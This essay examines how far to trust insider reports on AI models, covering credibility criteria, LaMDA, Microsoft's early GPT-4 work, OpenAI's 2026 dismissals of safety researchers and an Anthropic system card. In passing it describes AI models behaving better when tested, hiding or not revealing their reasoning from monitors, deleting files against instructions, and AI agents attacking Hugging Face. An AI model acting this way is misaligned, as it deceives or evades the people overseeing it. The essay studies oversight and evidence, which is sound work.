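# How far to believe insiders' reports on AI models, and how to check them

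## What makes a report about an AI model credible

Most public knowledge of how advanced AI models behave comes from the companies that build them, or from outsiders they give access to. A developer, meaning a company that trains and deploys a model, holds the model, its training records, its usage logs and staff messages about what went wrong. It publishes a selection of this information, usually in a system card, a document released with a new model that describes its tests and safeguards. Employees also publish their own accounts. An insider report is any published account of a model's behaviour, capability or risk by people who work for its developer. These reports are hard to judge because insiders are best placed to see a problem but often have the most to lose by describing it.

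Outside testing is only a partial remedy. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that most third-party assessments rest on public information and on products that anyone can use. Such information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether somebody softened or withheld a negative finding. Developers that grant deeper access usually do so under private contracts, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Several co-authors work at organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the demand for audits and also know those contracts at first hand.

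### Who writes the reports

Four groups write about AI models from first-hand evidence. Developer staff include the teams that compile system cards and individual engineers who post on personal accounts. Some developers invite outside testers to examine a model for a limited time, usually through a remote interface that takes text and returns the model's answers. Embedded evaluators are paid by an outside organisation but work inside the developer, with access to its internal systems, documents and staff. Anthropic and OpenAI adopted this arrangement in late 2026. Finally, anyone with an account can test the public product.

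The credibility of a report about an AI model depends on five properties, which the phrase "independent testing" tends to blur together. Access is what an evaluator may see and do. Competence is the ability to use that access well. It matters more here than in most fields because testing a model requires elicitation, the work of getting its best performance in a test. A clumsy tester gets poor performance from a capable model and so produces a falsely reassuring result. Independence is freedom from financial, career and contractual dependence on the developer. Publication rights determine who decides whether a finding appears and in what words. Checkability is whether a reader can confirm the result without taking anyone's word for it, for instance by rerunning the test.

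*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an independent evaluation as one in which evaluators use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. Evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests in practice, and have the means to continue over time. An evaluator may meet some of these conditions but not others. For example, one that is free to publish anything may rely on borrowed equipment that could be withdrawn at short notice, while a well-equipped one may need approval for everything it publishes.

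Adan and colleagues open with a 2025 joint exercise in which several governments' AI safety institutes tested AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, and its staff are listed as co-authors of the resulting report. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no document records Kenya running a model. In twelve other African evaluation projects, Adan and colleagues found at most partial independence wherever researchers designed an evaluation but did not control what it ran on. The sample is small and covers only projects with a public record, but any researcher who needs a company's systems for the next study has a reason to avoid findings that might end that access, even if nobody at the company asks for a change.

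| Author | Usual access | Dependence on the developer | Who decides on publication | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer staff | Widest, though often only one team's work | Salary, shares, career | The developer, unless an employee speaks out alone | Little beyond scores on public tests |
| Invited testers | Inputs and outputs, for a limited time | Contract, hope of another invitation | Depends on a contract that outsiders seldom see | Some results, once the model is public |
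| Embedded evaluators | Internal systems, documents and staff | Outside salary, but access at the developer's discretion | Depends on the agreement | Little, unless the evidence comes out with the conclusion |
| Users of the public product | Inputs and outputs of the released version | Slight: an account that the developer can close | The authors themselves | Most of it, while the model stays available |

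Competence has no column because it varies more within each row than between rows.

### What kind of claim it is

An author's credibility can vary from one statement to the next. If a report gives a model's score on a fixed set of tasks, and both the model and the tasks are public, a sceptic can rerun the test. Disputes tend to be about the set-up, such as how many attempts the testers allowed or how hard they worked to get the model's best performance.

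An observed behaviour is something a model reportedly did, such as deleting files against instructions. One authentic transcript proves that the model can do this. Establishing how often it does so also requires a count of the times it did not.

Claims such as "We found no sign of X" depend on the investigators' access and honesty more than other claims do. The investigators have no transcript to show, only a search that found nothing, so the claim is only as credible as the search. Readers need to know where the investigators looked, for how long, and whether they would have recognised X if they had seen it. A team that could only type questions and read answers would miss a problem visible only in the training records. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also cause the search to miss X, since a model may behave better under test than in ordinary use.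 Readers also have to trust the investigators to report what they found because, unlike an error in a published score, a finding removed before publication leaves no trace for a careful reader to find.

Reports about AI models also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers keep adjusting models and the software around them, so an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They sort audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" by how much the auditor must take on the company's word. An auditor could rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level, and they judge the top two levels not yet feasible. In January 2026, they estimated that the best current audits reached only the lowest level.

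Judgements of overall risk ("the danger of catastrophic misuse is low") combine all of these with assumptions about safeguards, future users and how much risk is tolerable. A developer may present such a judgement in a risk report, a written argument that the risk from its models is at a stated level. An argument that the risk is low nearly always depends on a claim of absence, and it cannot be stronger than that claim. The report's scope can also mislead. Brundage and colleagues warn against treating tests of one model as an assessment of the whole company, because a model that the developer uses only internally can also cause harm.

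### Goldman on choosing between experts

Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) addresses a general form of this difficulty: how a novice, someone with no usable opinion of their own on a subject, can reasonably trust one expert over a rival. Some earlier philosophers, including Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, had argued that a bare assertion gives the hearer some reason to believe it. Goldman leaves that question open and focuses on how evidence about the speaker can strengthen or cancel such a reason. In one of his examples, a driver sits in a parked car with eyes closed and hears someone describe the make and colour of each passing car. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions until looking up and seeing that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

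A juror who didn't see the crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Similarly, an outsider who knows nothing about an AI model can often find out whether an insider had access to it and is competent to judge it.

Goldman lists five sources of evidence for judging experts whose authority rests on knowledge: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, third-party appraisals (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Arguments are of limited help because novices can seldom judge the premises. But novices can notice when one side answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman considers this a fair but inconclusive sign of greater expertise, and warns that well-coached speakers can imitate it. The developer chooses which objections a system card raises, so readers see such an exchange only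 if an informed outsider replies.

His treatment of agreement is the most useful part for AI. Let H be a hypothesis, for instance that a model is safe. Write X(H) for the fact that expert X believes H, and Y(H) for the same about expert Y. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours H: it is the probability of the evidence if H is true, divided by its probability if H is false. For the two experts together it comes to

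[P(X(H) | H) ÷ P(X(H) | not H)] × [P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) ÷ P(Y(H) | X(H) and not H)].

The first bracket is the weight of X's opinion alone, and the second is what Y's agreement adds. If Y is equally likely to agree with X whether H is true or false, the second bracket equals 1 and Y adds nothing. Someone who echoes X 40% of the time, whether H is true or false, adds no more than someone who always does. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

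On Goldman's analysis, twenty employees who all read the same internal summary may provide no more evidence than one of them would, and an outside reviewer who repeats the developer's conclusion may add nothing to it. Someone else's agreement does add support if they reached the belief separately, such as through an independent experiment, or if they examined the original source's reasons critically enough that they would have caught a mistake. A reviewer who works entirely from the developer's own evidence can therefore still add something, provided that the evidence contains enough to expose an error.

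Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best source. They are useful because anyone can eventually check some claims that only experts could judge at first. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether an eclipse would darken Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it does. Likewise, the public can check a developer's forecast of what its model can do once they start using the model. A claim that the model has no concealed fault may never become checkable, so a good record on other questions supports it only indirectly. Most of these tests also take some expertise to apply well. A complete novice, for example, may not notice that an answer to an objection misses the point.

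### Merton on insiders and outsiders

Goldman's juror prefers the witness who stood closer. In *Insiders and Outsiders*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1972) examined whether closeness makes for better knowledge in general. He described an Insider doctrine, that members of a group have privileged access to certain knowledge that outsiders cannot have because of their social position, and an Outsider doctrine, that knowledge requires detachment. His main case was the call for a "black social science", which he took as the prototype for similar claims on behalf of a sex, an age group, a religion or a nation.

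Merton found both the insider and outsider doctrines inadequate when they rest on a single affiliation. He based his argument on status sets, the several social positions that one person occupies at the same time. An embedded evaluator, for example, is an outsider by payroll but an insider by daily work, and may also be a former colleague of the people under review and a possible applicant for a job at the company. No single label is enough to predict what such a person will notice or be willing to report. *How to Study Religion?* recounts in its survey of the debate that later work on method often treats insider and outsider as the ends of a continuum.

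Outsiders can have an advantage in what they learn as well as in what they are free to publish. According to *Lessons from insiders*, an article on research into victims of crime, scholars have traditionally claimed that outsiders can ask naive questions and that some people will confide in a "professional stranger" sooner than in someone from their own circle. An engineer, for example, may tell a visiting evaluator things she would not tell her manager. Critics usually say that outsiders fail to understand the people they study, and an outside tester can similarly misread an unfamiliar AI system.

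Merton was writing about social groups, so the analogy with AI developers has a limit. Much of what separates a developer's staff from everyone else is access to systems and documents, which the company can choose to share. Merton ended his essay by discussing exchange between insiders and outsiders, and in AI that exchange depends largely on the terms the developer offers.

### What "nothing serious found" is worth

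A small calculation shows how an assessor's access and candour trade off. Suppose an assessor reports "nothing serious found", and assessors never raise false alarms, so a safe model always gets this verdict. A model with a serious problem also gets it if the assessor misses the problem, or finds it and hides it. If the assessor catches a share d of serious problems and publishes a share p of those, the likelihood ratio in favour of safety is 1 ÷ (1 − d × p). The last column of the table gives the remaining chance of a serious problem for a reader who put it at 20% beforehand.

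| Assessor | Catches | Publishes | Likelihood ratio | Remaining chance of a serious problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider, fully candid | 30% | All | 1/0.7, about 1.4 | 15% |
| Insider, fully candid | 90% | All | 1/0.1 = 10 | 2% |
| Insider who hides half | 90% | Half | 1/0.55, about 1.8 | 12% |
| Insider who hides two thirds | 90% | One third | 1/0.7, about 1.4 | 15% |

A candid insider's report is much stronger evidence than an outsider's. An insider who hides half of the findings loses most of that advantage, and one who hides two thirds loses all of it. Doubt about the insider's candour also removes much of the advantage. A reader who thinks the insider is equally likely to be fully candid or to hide half should use a ratio of about 3, well below the midpoint between 10 (fully candid) and 1.8 (hides half).

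To judge whether concealment on that scale is realistic, Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies with non-profit sponsors, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. The gap could also have innocent causes, since companies may put their money into drugs that already look promising. But if both groups studied equally good drugs by equally good methods, about seven in eight of the unfavourable conclusions expected from the companies never appeared.

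A report's credibility also depends on whether the developer can rewrite it or only block it. In the table, hiding means publishing "nothing serious found" after the insider has found a problem, which requires control over the wording. If the developer can only block reports, it can suppress a bad one, but a clean one appears only when the assessor found nothing, and the clean report's ratio returns to 10. This holds for a single assessment. A developer could instead hire five assessors in turn and publish one clean report. If each catches 90% of problems and they miss them independently, at least one of the five will miss a given problem 41% of the time, and the ratio falls to 2.4. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

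### Admissions and silence

Insiders' reluctance to report a model's problems makes a clean report less credible, but it makes a report of problems more credible. Goldman holds that when two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, that person loses much of their credibility. By the same reasoning, a statement that goes against the speaker's interests is more credible, because the speaker had a motive to keep quiet and hardly any to invent it.

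Some assumed figures that allow for false alarms show the difference. A critic who profits from alarm catches and announces 30% of serious problems, but also announces problems in 10% of safe models. The critic's announcement is therefore three times as likely when the model has a serious problem as when it is safe. An employee catches 90% of serious problems, discloses half of those, and wrongly accuses the employer's model in only 1% of safe cases, so the employee's disclosure is 45 times as likely when the problem is real. The employee's silence about the other half hardly matters to someone reading an actual disclosure.

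Deciding which statements run against an author's interest takes some care. "Our model may be dangerously capable" sounds like a confession but can also serve as an advertisement. Admitting a minor fault can make readers more likely to believe a larger reassurance a few pages later. Outside researchers have interests too. Goldman notes that a whole research community may exaggerate the strength of its evidence to improve its chances of funding. An embarrassing and specific admission, such as that a safeguard was switched off for a month, is harder to dismiss as self-serving than a general warning about powerful technology.

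Readers can learn little from a missing report unless they know that an assessment took place. In the earlier example, the insider catches 90% of serious problems and the developer blocks half of the bad reports. If one clean report in ten also goes unpublished for a mundane reason such as lack of time, no report appears in 46% of cases where the model has a serious problem: 45% from blocked findings and 1% from unpublished reports that missed the problem. If the model is safe, no report appears in 10% of cases. A reader who knows about the assessment should therefore treat a missing report as evidence of a problem, since it is 4.6 times as likely when there is one. For a reader who has heard nothing and thinks there was only a one in twenty chance of an assessment, the probability of seeing no report is 97.3% if the model has a serious problem and 95.5% if it is safe, a ratio of just 1.02.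 A developer that announces beforehand who will examine its model and when the results are due therefore gives readers reason to suspect a problem if no report appears.

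## Individual insiders as witnesses: LaMDA, early GPT-4 and the OpenAI dismissals

Some claims about AI models rest on the word of a few people because nobody else had the same access. In 2022 a Google engineer claimed that the chatbot LaMDA was sentient. In 2023 a Microsoft team reported signs of general intelligence in a version of GPT-4 that the public never used. In autumn 2026 three safety researchers said that OpenAI had dismissed them on a pretext.

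### Lemoine and LaMDA

LaMDA was a Google chatbot system that was not yet open to the public in early 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, began talking to it in autumn 2021 to test whether it produced discriminatory or hateful speech. Nitasha Tiku told his story in the Washington Post article *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (2022). Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA was a person, and in April 2022 he sent Google executives a document arguing that it was sentient, meaning capable of feelings and experiences. Google rejected the argument. In June it put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules, and he then published a long transcript of his conversations with LaMDA. Google dismissed him in July.

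Lemoine and a colleague assembled the transcript from several separate chat sessions. They said they had edited their own prompts for readability but not the model's answers. Near the start, Lemoine told the model he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether this was true. The model emphatically agreed. In another passage, it listed time with friends and family among its pleasures, though it had neither.

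LaMDA's training gives an ordinary explanation for such answers. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan et al., 2022), Google's technical paper on the model, describes how paid raters judged whether replies were sensible, specific and interesting, and how Google then tuned the model towards replies that scored well. When a chatbot is asked about its inner life, a vivid first-person reply scores well on all three counts, whether or not the chatbot has an inner life. Google published the paper months before Lemoine went public, so the best evidence against his reading of the transcript was already available to outsiders.

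Google's spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said that ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and found that the evidence did not support them. He added that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that Google knew of nobody else who had made such claims. This is some evidence against Lemoine's account, since those people had similar access. But Google released none of their conversations, so readers could not check what the company said.

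People outside Google could not run the same conversations, because they had no account and no copy of the model. The exception was Tiku, whom Lemoine invited to try it. When she asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered that it was a dialogue agent. Lemoine said she had never treated it like a person, so it had acted like the robot she expected. If he was right, the model's answers followed each questioner's expectations, and neither his transcript nor hers was evidence about sentience. In August 2022 Google began letting the public try LaMDA, but only in a restricted demonstration with set tasks, such as a conversation about dogs.

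Researchers who study AI consciousness now give little weight to a model's statements about itself without other evidence. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, drew 14 "indicator properties" from scientific theories of consciousness and looked for them in how a system works. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a particular concept into a running model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Because he knew which concept he had inserted, he could check the model's answer. The best model he tested detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and he did not take this as evidence of consciousness. The experiment requires control of the model's internals, which Lemoine did not have.

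### Microsoft's unreleased GPT-4

Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. They had spent months working with an earlier version while OpenAI was still developing it. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI and was building GPT-4 into its own products, which gave the team unusual access and their employer a large stake in the result.

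Bubeck and colleagues did not know what was in GPT-4's training data, so they assumed that the model might have seen every existing benchmark. They invented new tasks, an approach they compared to psychology. They asked the model for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes, and for a way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They also asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams, then removed the horn from the code and asked the model to put it back. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early, incomplete version of an artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with broad abilities at or above the human level.

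The Microsoft researchers conceded that their approach was "somewhat subjective and informal" and might not meet the standards of scientific evaluation. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Cade Metz of the New York Times that their paper was an example of big companies using the research-paper format for public relations. In *Microsoft Says New A.I. Shows Signs of Human Reasoning* (2023), Metz reported that outside experts could not verify the claims because the team had tested a version without the later safety training. Microsoft said that the public version was less powerful. An outsider who failed to reproduce a result therefore could not tell whether the team had exaggerated or the model had changed.

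Several of the narrower observations could be tested on the released model and held up fairly well. Bubeck and colleagues reported that their version solved 82% of HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. OpenAI's technical report gave 67% for GPT-4. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), working outside both companies, tested the public model for *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* and got 88%. The figure fell to 76% when they added stricter tests to catch faulty programs that the original tests missed. The Microsoft team had not exaggerated the model's coding ability, but the benchmark they used was too lenient.

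The weaknesses they reported held up too. They had found that the model planned badly because it wrote its answer word by word without looking ahead. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues (2023) gave the released GPT-4 formal planning problems, and it produced a workable plan about 12% of the time. Nobody could confirm or refute the main claim in the same way, because it depended on what one counts as general intelligence. Evaluators of similar claims now use problems that they keep secret or write after the model's training, run each one many times, and report failures as well as successes.

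### What months with a model can teach

Time with a model matters most for detecting rare behaviour. If a model does something alarming in one conversation out of 1,000, a tester who holds 100 conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing it, while an employee who reads 5,000 has a chance above 99%. A hundred clean conversations are weak evidence of safety, since about one tester in 20 would miss even a fault that occurs in 3% of conversations.

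The same exposure can also lead to a misleading report. In 5,000 conversations, the employee can expect to see the one-in-1,000 behaviour about five times. Those five transcripts make the behaviour look common to a reader who doesn't know about the other 4,995. Lemoine didn't state in his edited document how many sessions he had left out. Bubeck and colleagues also chose many of their examples by hand, though they published failures and, for some tasks, scores.

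Insiders can also watch a model change. The Microsoft team asked for the unicorn three times over about a month and saw the drawing improve as OpenAI refined the model. In a later lecture at MIT, Bubeck said that the drawings got worse once OpenAI began training the model for safety, which suggests that safety training can weaken unrelated abilities. Outsiders could not check his report because OpenAI never released the intermediate versions.

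Some staff know what behaviour was rewarded in training, which can be more useful than any number of conversations with the model. A model's agreement with a user is little evidence of anything if the developer rewarded it for pleasing answers. Written reasoning that shows no bad intentions is also weaker evidence than it seems if the developer penalised the model for writing them down. But people with access to a model don't always know how it was trained. The Microsoft team had access to GPT-4 for months and still did not know what was in its training data.

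Familiarity can distort judgement too. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day learns which phrasings produce interesting replies, and may stop noticing how much the replies depend on them. Lemoine coached Tiku on how to address LaMDA, and the replies became more fluent. He also told her that he had concluded as a priest, not as a scientist, that LaMDA was a person, and had then run experiments to prove it. Attachment of this kind is a reason to have someone else choose the prompts, but not to ignore what the person saw.

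### The OpenAI dismissals

Unlike Lemoine and the Microsoft team, the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 made claims mainly about their employer rather than about a model. But the dispute grew out of a question about models, which was whether people can still read an AI system's reasoning. Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had led a 2025 paper on the "chain of thought", the working that some models write out before they answer and that staff can read to catch misbehaviour. In the summer of 2026 Balesni argued inside OpenAI that companies should agree not to build models that hide this working, and Korbak raised similar concerns. Both also worked on OpenAI's inquiry into the July attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that examined the records. The third,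 Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6 Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. The Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of what followed. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, and METR had hired him as a contractor to help read the Hugging Face logs. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving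 confidential information to The Information. A week after the phone checks, OpenAI dismissed all three researchers.

They published a letter to OpenAI's leadership on 8 October, and each added an account of what the company had told them. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that he was dismissed over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni said that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the stated reason was her access to an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and never removed it, though she had asked it to. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake in September and reported it at once. All three say they never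 shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also alleged a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. The Indian Express printed the full statement in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that each researcher had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI has not said publicly what information they mishandled. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

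OpenAI had good reason to worry about its secrets. On 13 October the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* describes staff complaints, some from before ChatGPT's release in 2022, that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects. A company that has begun to tighten its security will probably punish conduct it once tolerated, whether or not the people involved are its critics.

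On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI to say what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked it to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that they set a deadline of 13 November for answers.

### What a dissenting employee's word is worth

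Korbak can testify first-hand to what OpenAI told him in the meeting, but not to why the company decided to dismiss him. He wrote only that he "believed" his warnings about monitoring were the reason. Balesni's report that former colleagues are afraid to speak is second-hand. It is also hard to check, because staff who thought the dismissals were fair would also keep quiet.

On both sides' accounts, contact with outside safety researchers was part of the case for the dismissals. OpenAI has not tied the dismissals to METR, but its spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal and that this was not the sole reason for the dismissals, which implies that it was one of them. The Signal chats were with a man working on METR's inquiry. The two sides disagree about whether that contact broke the rules, and whether OpenAI would have dismissed staff who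 were less critical of the company for the same conduct.

The researchers' accounts are more specific than OpenAI's, which gives OpenAI more to disprove. Balesni says that he had authorisation to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and Wang says that she asked the IT department to remove her access to the inbox. If either statement is false, OpenAI probably has the records to show it. OpenAI's allegation of a wider breach of trust is too vague for the researchers to answer. This difference somewhat favours the researchers, but an employer with a good case might also keep quiet, out of respect for privacy or on legal advice. The messages themselves would be better evidence than either side's description of them, but some may no longer exist because of the settings the researchers chose.

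OpenAI also said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping models' reasoning readable and bringing in outside auditors. The blogger thezvi objects in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it. Goldman's reasoning about experts who merely echo others implies that such agreement is no evidence of sincerity.

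Many critics cited an earlier case, OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks (Silicon, *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*). Aschenbrenner says that he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board, and that his conversations with outside colleagues were within the company's norms. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* sets out this defence at length. The cases are similar, but OpenAI disputes his account as well. Several unproven accusations form a pattern only if some of them are likely to be true on their own evidence.

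Employees' claims deserve more trust when an outsider can later check them. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a joint safety board. Microsoft denied using GPT-4 in the tests, then reversed itself. The US lawmakers Warren and Trahan raised the episode in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. House Democrats gave another example in their 29 October letter, citing the New York Times. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast. The attack showed that the warning had been sound, but the public learned of the warning only afterwards.

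The dismissed researchers also made a prediction. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors "much more limited access and scope". OpenAI has not ended its work with METR, and on 16 November it named METR among four organisations that would assess its models from inside the company. There is more support for the fear about limited access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes outside researchers who consider the access far narrower than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that by early December Apollo Research, one of the four, was publicly disputing its terms. But narrow terms do not prove that OpenAI used the dismissals as a pretext, because Korbak and a vice president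 had already disagreed about how much METR should see before anyone was dismissed.

Whatever OpenAI's motive, the dismissals may make later reports about its models less reliable. In a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva (2026) reposted, Balesni said former colleagues worried about searches of their personal phones. Outside evaluators depend on staff to tell them where to look, so they will catch fewer problems if staff become more cautious.

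### Whistleblower protection for AI staff

Until 2024, contracts were the main obstacle for departing OpenAI staff who wanted to speak out. In May of that year, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people who left could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms. In June, a group of current and former OpenAI employees asked AI companies to let staff raise risks internally and in public without retaliation, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024). In July, whistleblowers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive, according to the Press Herald (2024). The Commission's rules forbid companies to obstruct reports to it about securities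 violations, but an AI model can be dangerous without any breach of securities law.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is the most direct protection for insiders in the United States. It covers employees of the most advanced AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them when they report violations of the Act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors, or colleagues with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

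Outside evaluators such as METR are not on that list, and neither are journalists, so the Act would not protect Korbak's messages to METR merely because they concerned safety. His warnings to managers about unreadable reasoning might qualify if he could show that he had reasonable cause to see a danger on that scale. Ordinary disagreement about how to design a model probably would not qualify.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, proposed federal protection for AI workers who report security vulnerabilities, legal violations or dangers to public safety. The European Commission opened a confidential channel for reports to its AI Office in November 2025. From August 2026, the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. Those rules protect public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when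 the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

The California Act could also bring confidential evidence before a judge. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. The developer would have to show what the policy was, how the employee allegedly violated it and how it treated other staff who did the same, because a general reference to a breach of trust would not meet that standard.

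## Developers' own system cards: what they claim and what they show

Few AI workers speak out on their own, as Lemoine and the three OpenAI researchers did. Most of what insiders report about a model appears in its system card, which the company publishes in its own name. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, but many readers will want only its conclusions about danger.

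A developer reaches such a conclusion in six steps. It describes a threat, such as a group trying to design a new pathogen. It sets a threshold, the level of ability at which a model would make that threat much worse. It picks proxy tests, because nobody can safely test that ability directly. Its staff then elicit the model's best performance, record the results and infer whether the model has crossed the threshold. A mistake at any step can make the conclusion wrong even when every published score is correct.

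### One claim from threat to verdict

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while only vetted customers get Mythos, which has looser limits on biology and cybersecurity. In September 2026 Anthropic concluded that the model does not cross "CB-2", the company's threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons.

The threat is a well-funded team that would normally have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists to design and use a new weapon. A model crosses the threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for that specialist. The definition makes clear what Anthropic fears but includes no score, so Anthropic's staff decide when a model meets it.

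Anthropic tested the model in several ways. In red-teaming, experts in fields such as virology and chemical defence tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 3 meant advice as good as a knowledgeable specialist's, and a 4 meant rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. In a tabletop exercise, biologists working with AI specialists devised a defence against an engineered crop disease. The biotech company Dyno Therapeutics supplied two automated tests, one on RNA sequences and one on the protein shells of viruses that carry gene therapies. The data were unpublished, so the model is very unlikely to have memorised the answers.

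| Test | Result | Which way it points |
|---|---|---|
| Biology experts' ratings | Median of 2 out of 4 | Below the threshold |
| Chemistry experts' ratings | Two found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert; a third gave it 0 | Below the threshold |
| Attack planning by Anthropic's own science fellows | Plans only marginally feasible | Below the threshold |
| Tabletop exercise | Graders could not reliably tell generalists' plans from specialists' | Towards the threshold |
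| RNA task | Better than three quarters of 57 skilled people at design, and better than 90% at prediction | Towards the threshold |
| Virus-shell task | Beat a specialised protein model, the mark Anthropic had set | Towards the threshold |

Readers have to take Anthropic's word for most of the top half of this table. In its account of the exercises, Anthropic does not include the conversations, name the experts, or explain how it chose or paid them.

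Readers have to trust Anthropic more on elicitation. Most participants used an earlier version of the model without its safeguards against harmful requests, because a model that refuses to answer looks less capable than it is. Anthropic says this version was representative, but outsiders cannot check that. It also suspects that this version reasoned somewhat worse than the finished model, which matters because the verdict depends on weaknesses in the model's reasoning. Anthropic says that it saw similar weaknesses in the finished model, and that the possible difference modestly lowers its confidence.

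The last step is the hardest to follow. Anthropic had set thresholds for "notable capability" on the two automated tests, and the model passed the one for the virus-shell task and the lower of two for the RNA task. Anthropic still concluded that the model fell short, because it rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, sometimes misstated published findings and presented guesses as firm estimates. That conclusion is consistent with the test results, since Anthropic treats the automated tests as early indicators that cannot settle the question alone. But Anthropic does not state what combination of results would have changed its verdict, such as how many experts would have needed to give the model a 4.

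Anthropic also compared the new model with its predecessor, Mythos 5, and found much the same weaknesses. But the June card for Mythos 5, *Claude Fable 5*, described the CB-2 judgement as "much less clear" than for earlier models. Because the September verdict rests partly on this comparison, it is open to the same doubt. Anthropic did give both models stricter biological safeguards than its weaker models, so a wrong verdict would do less harm.

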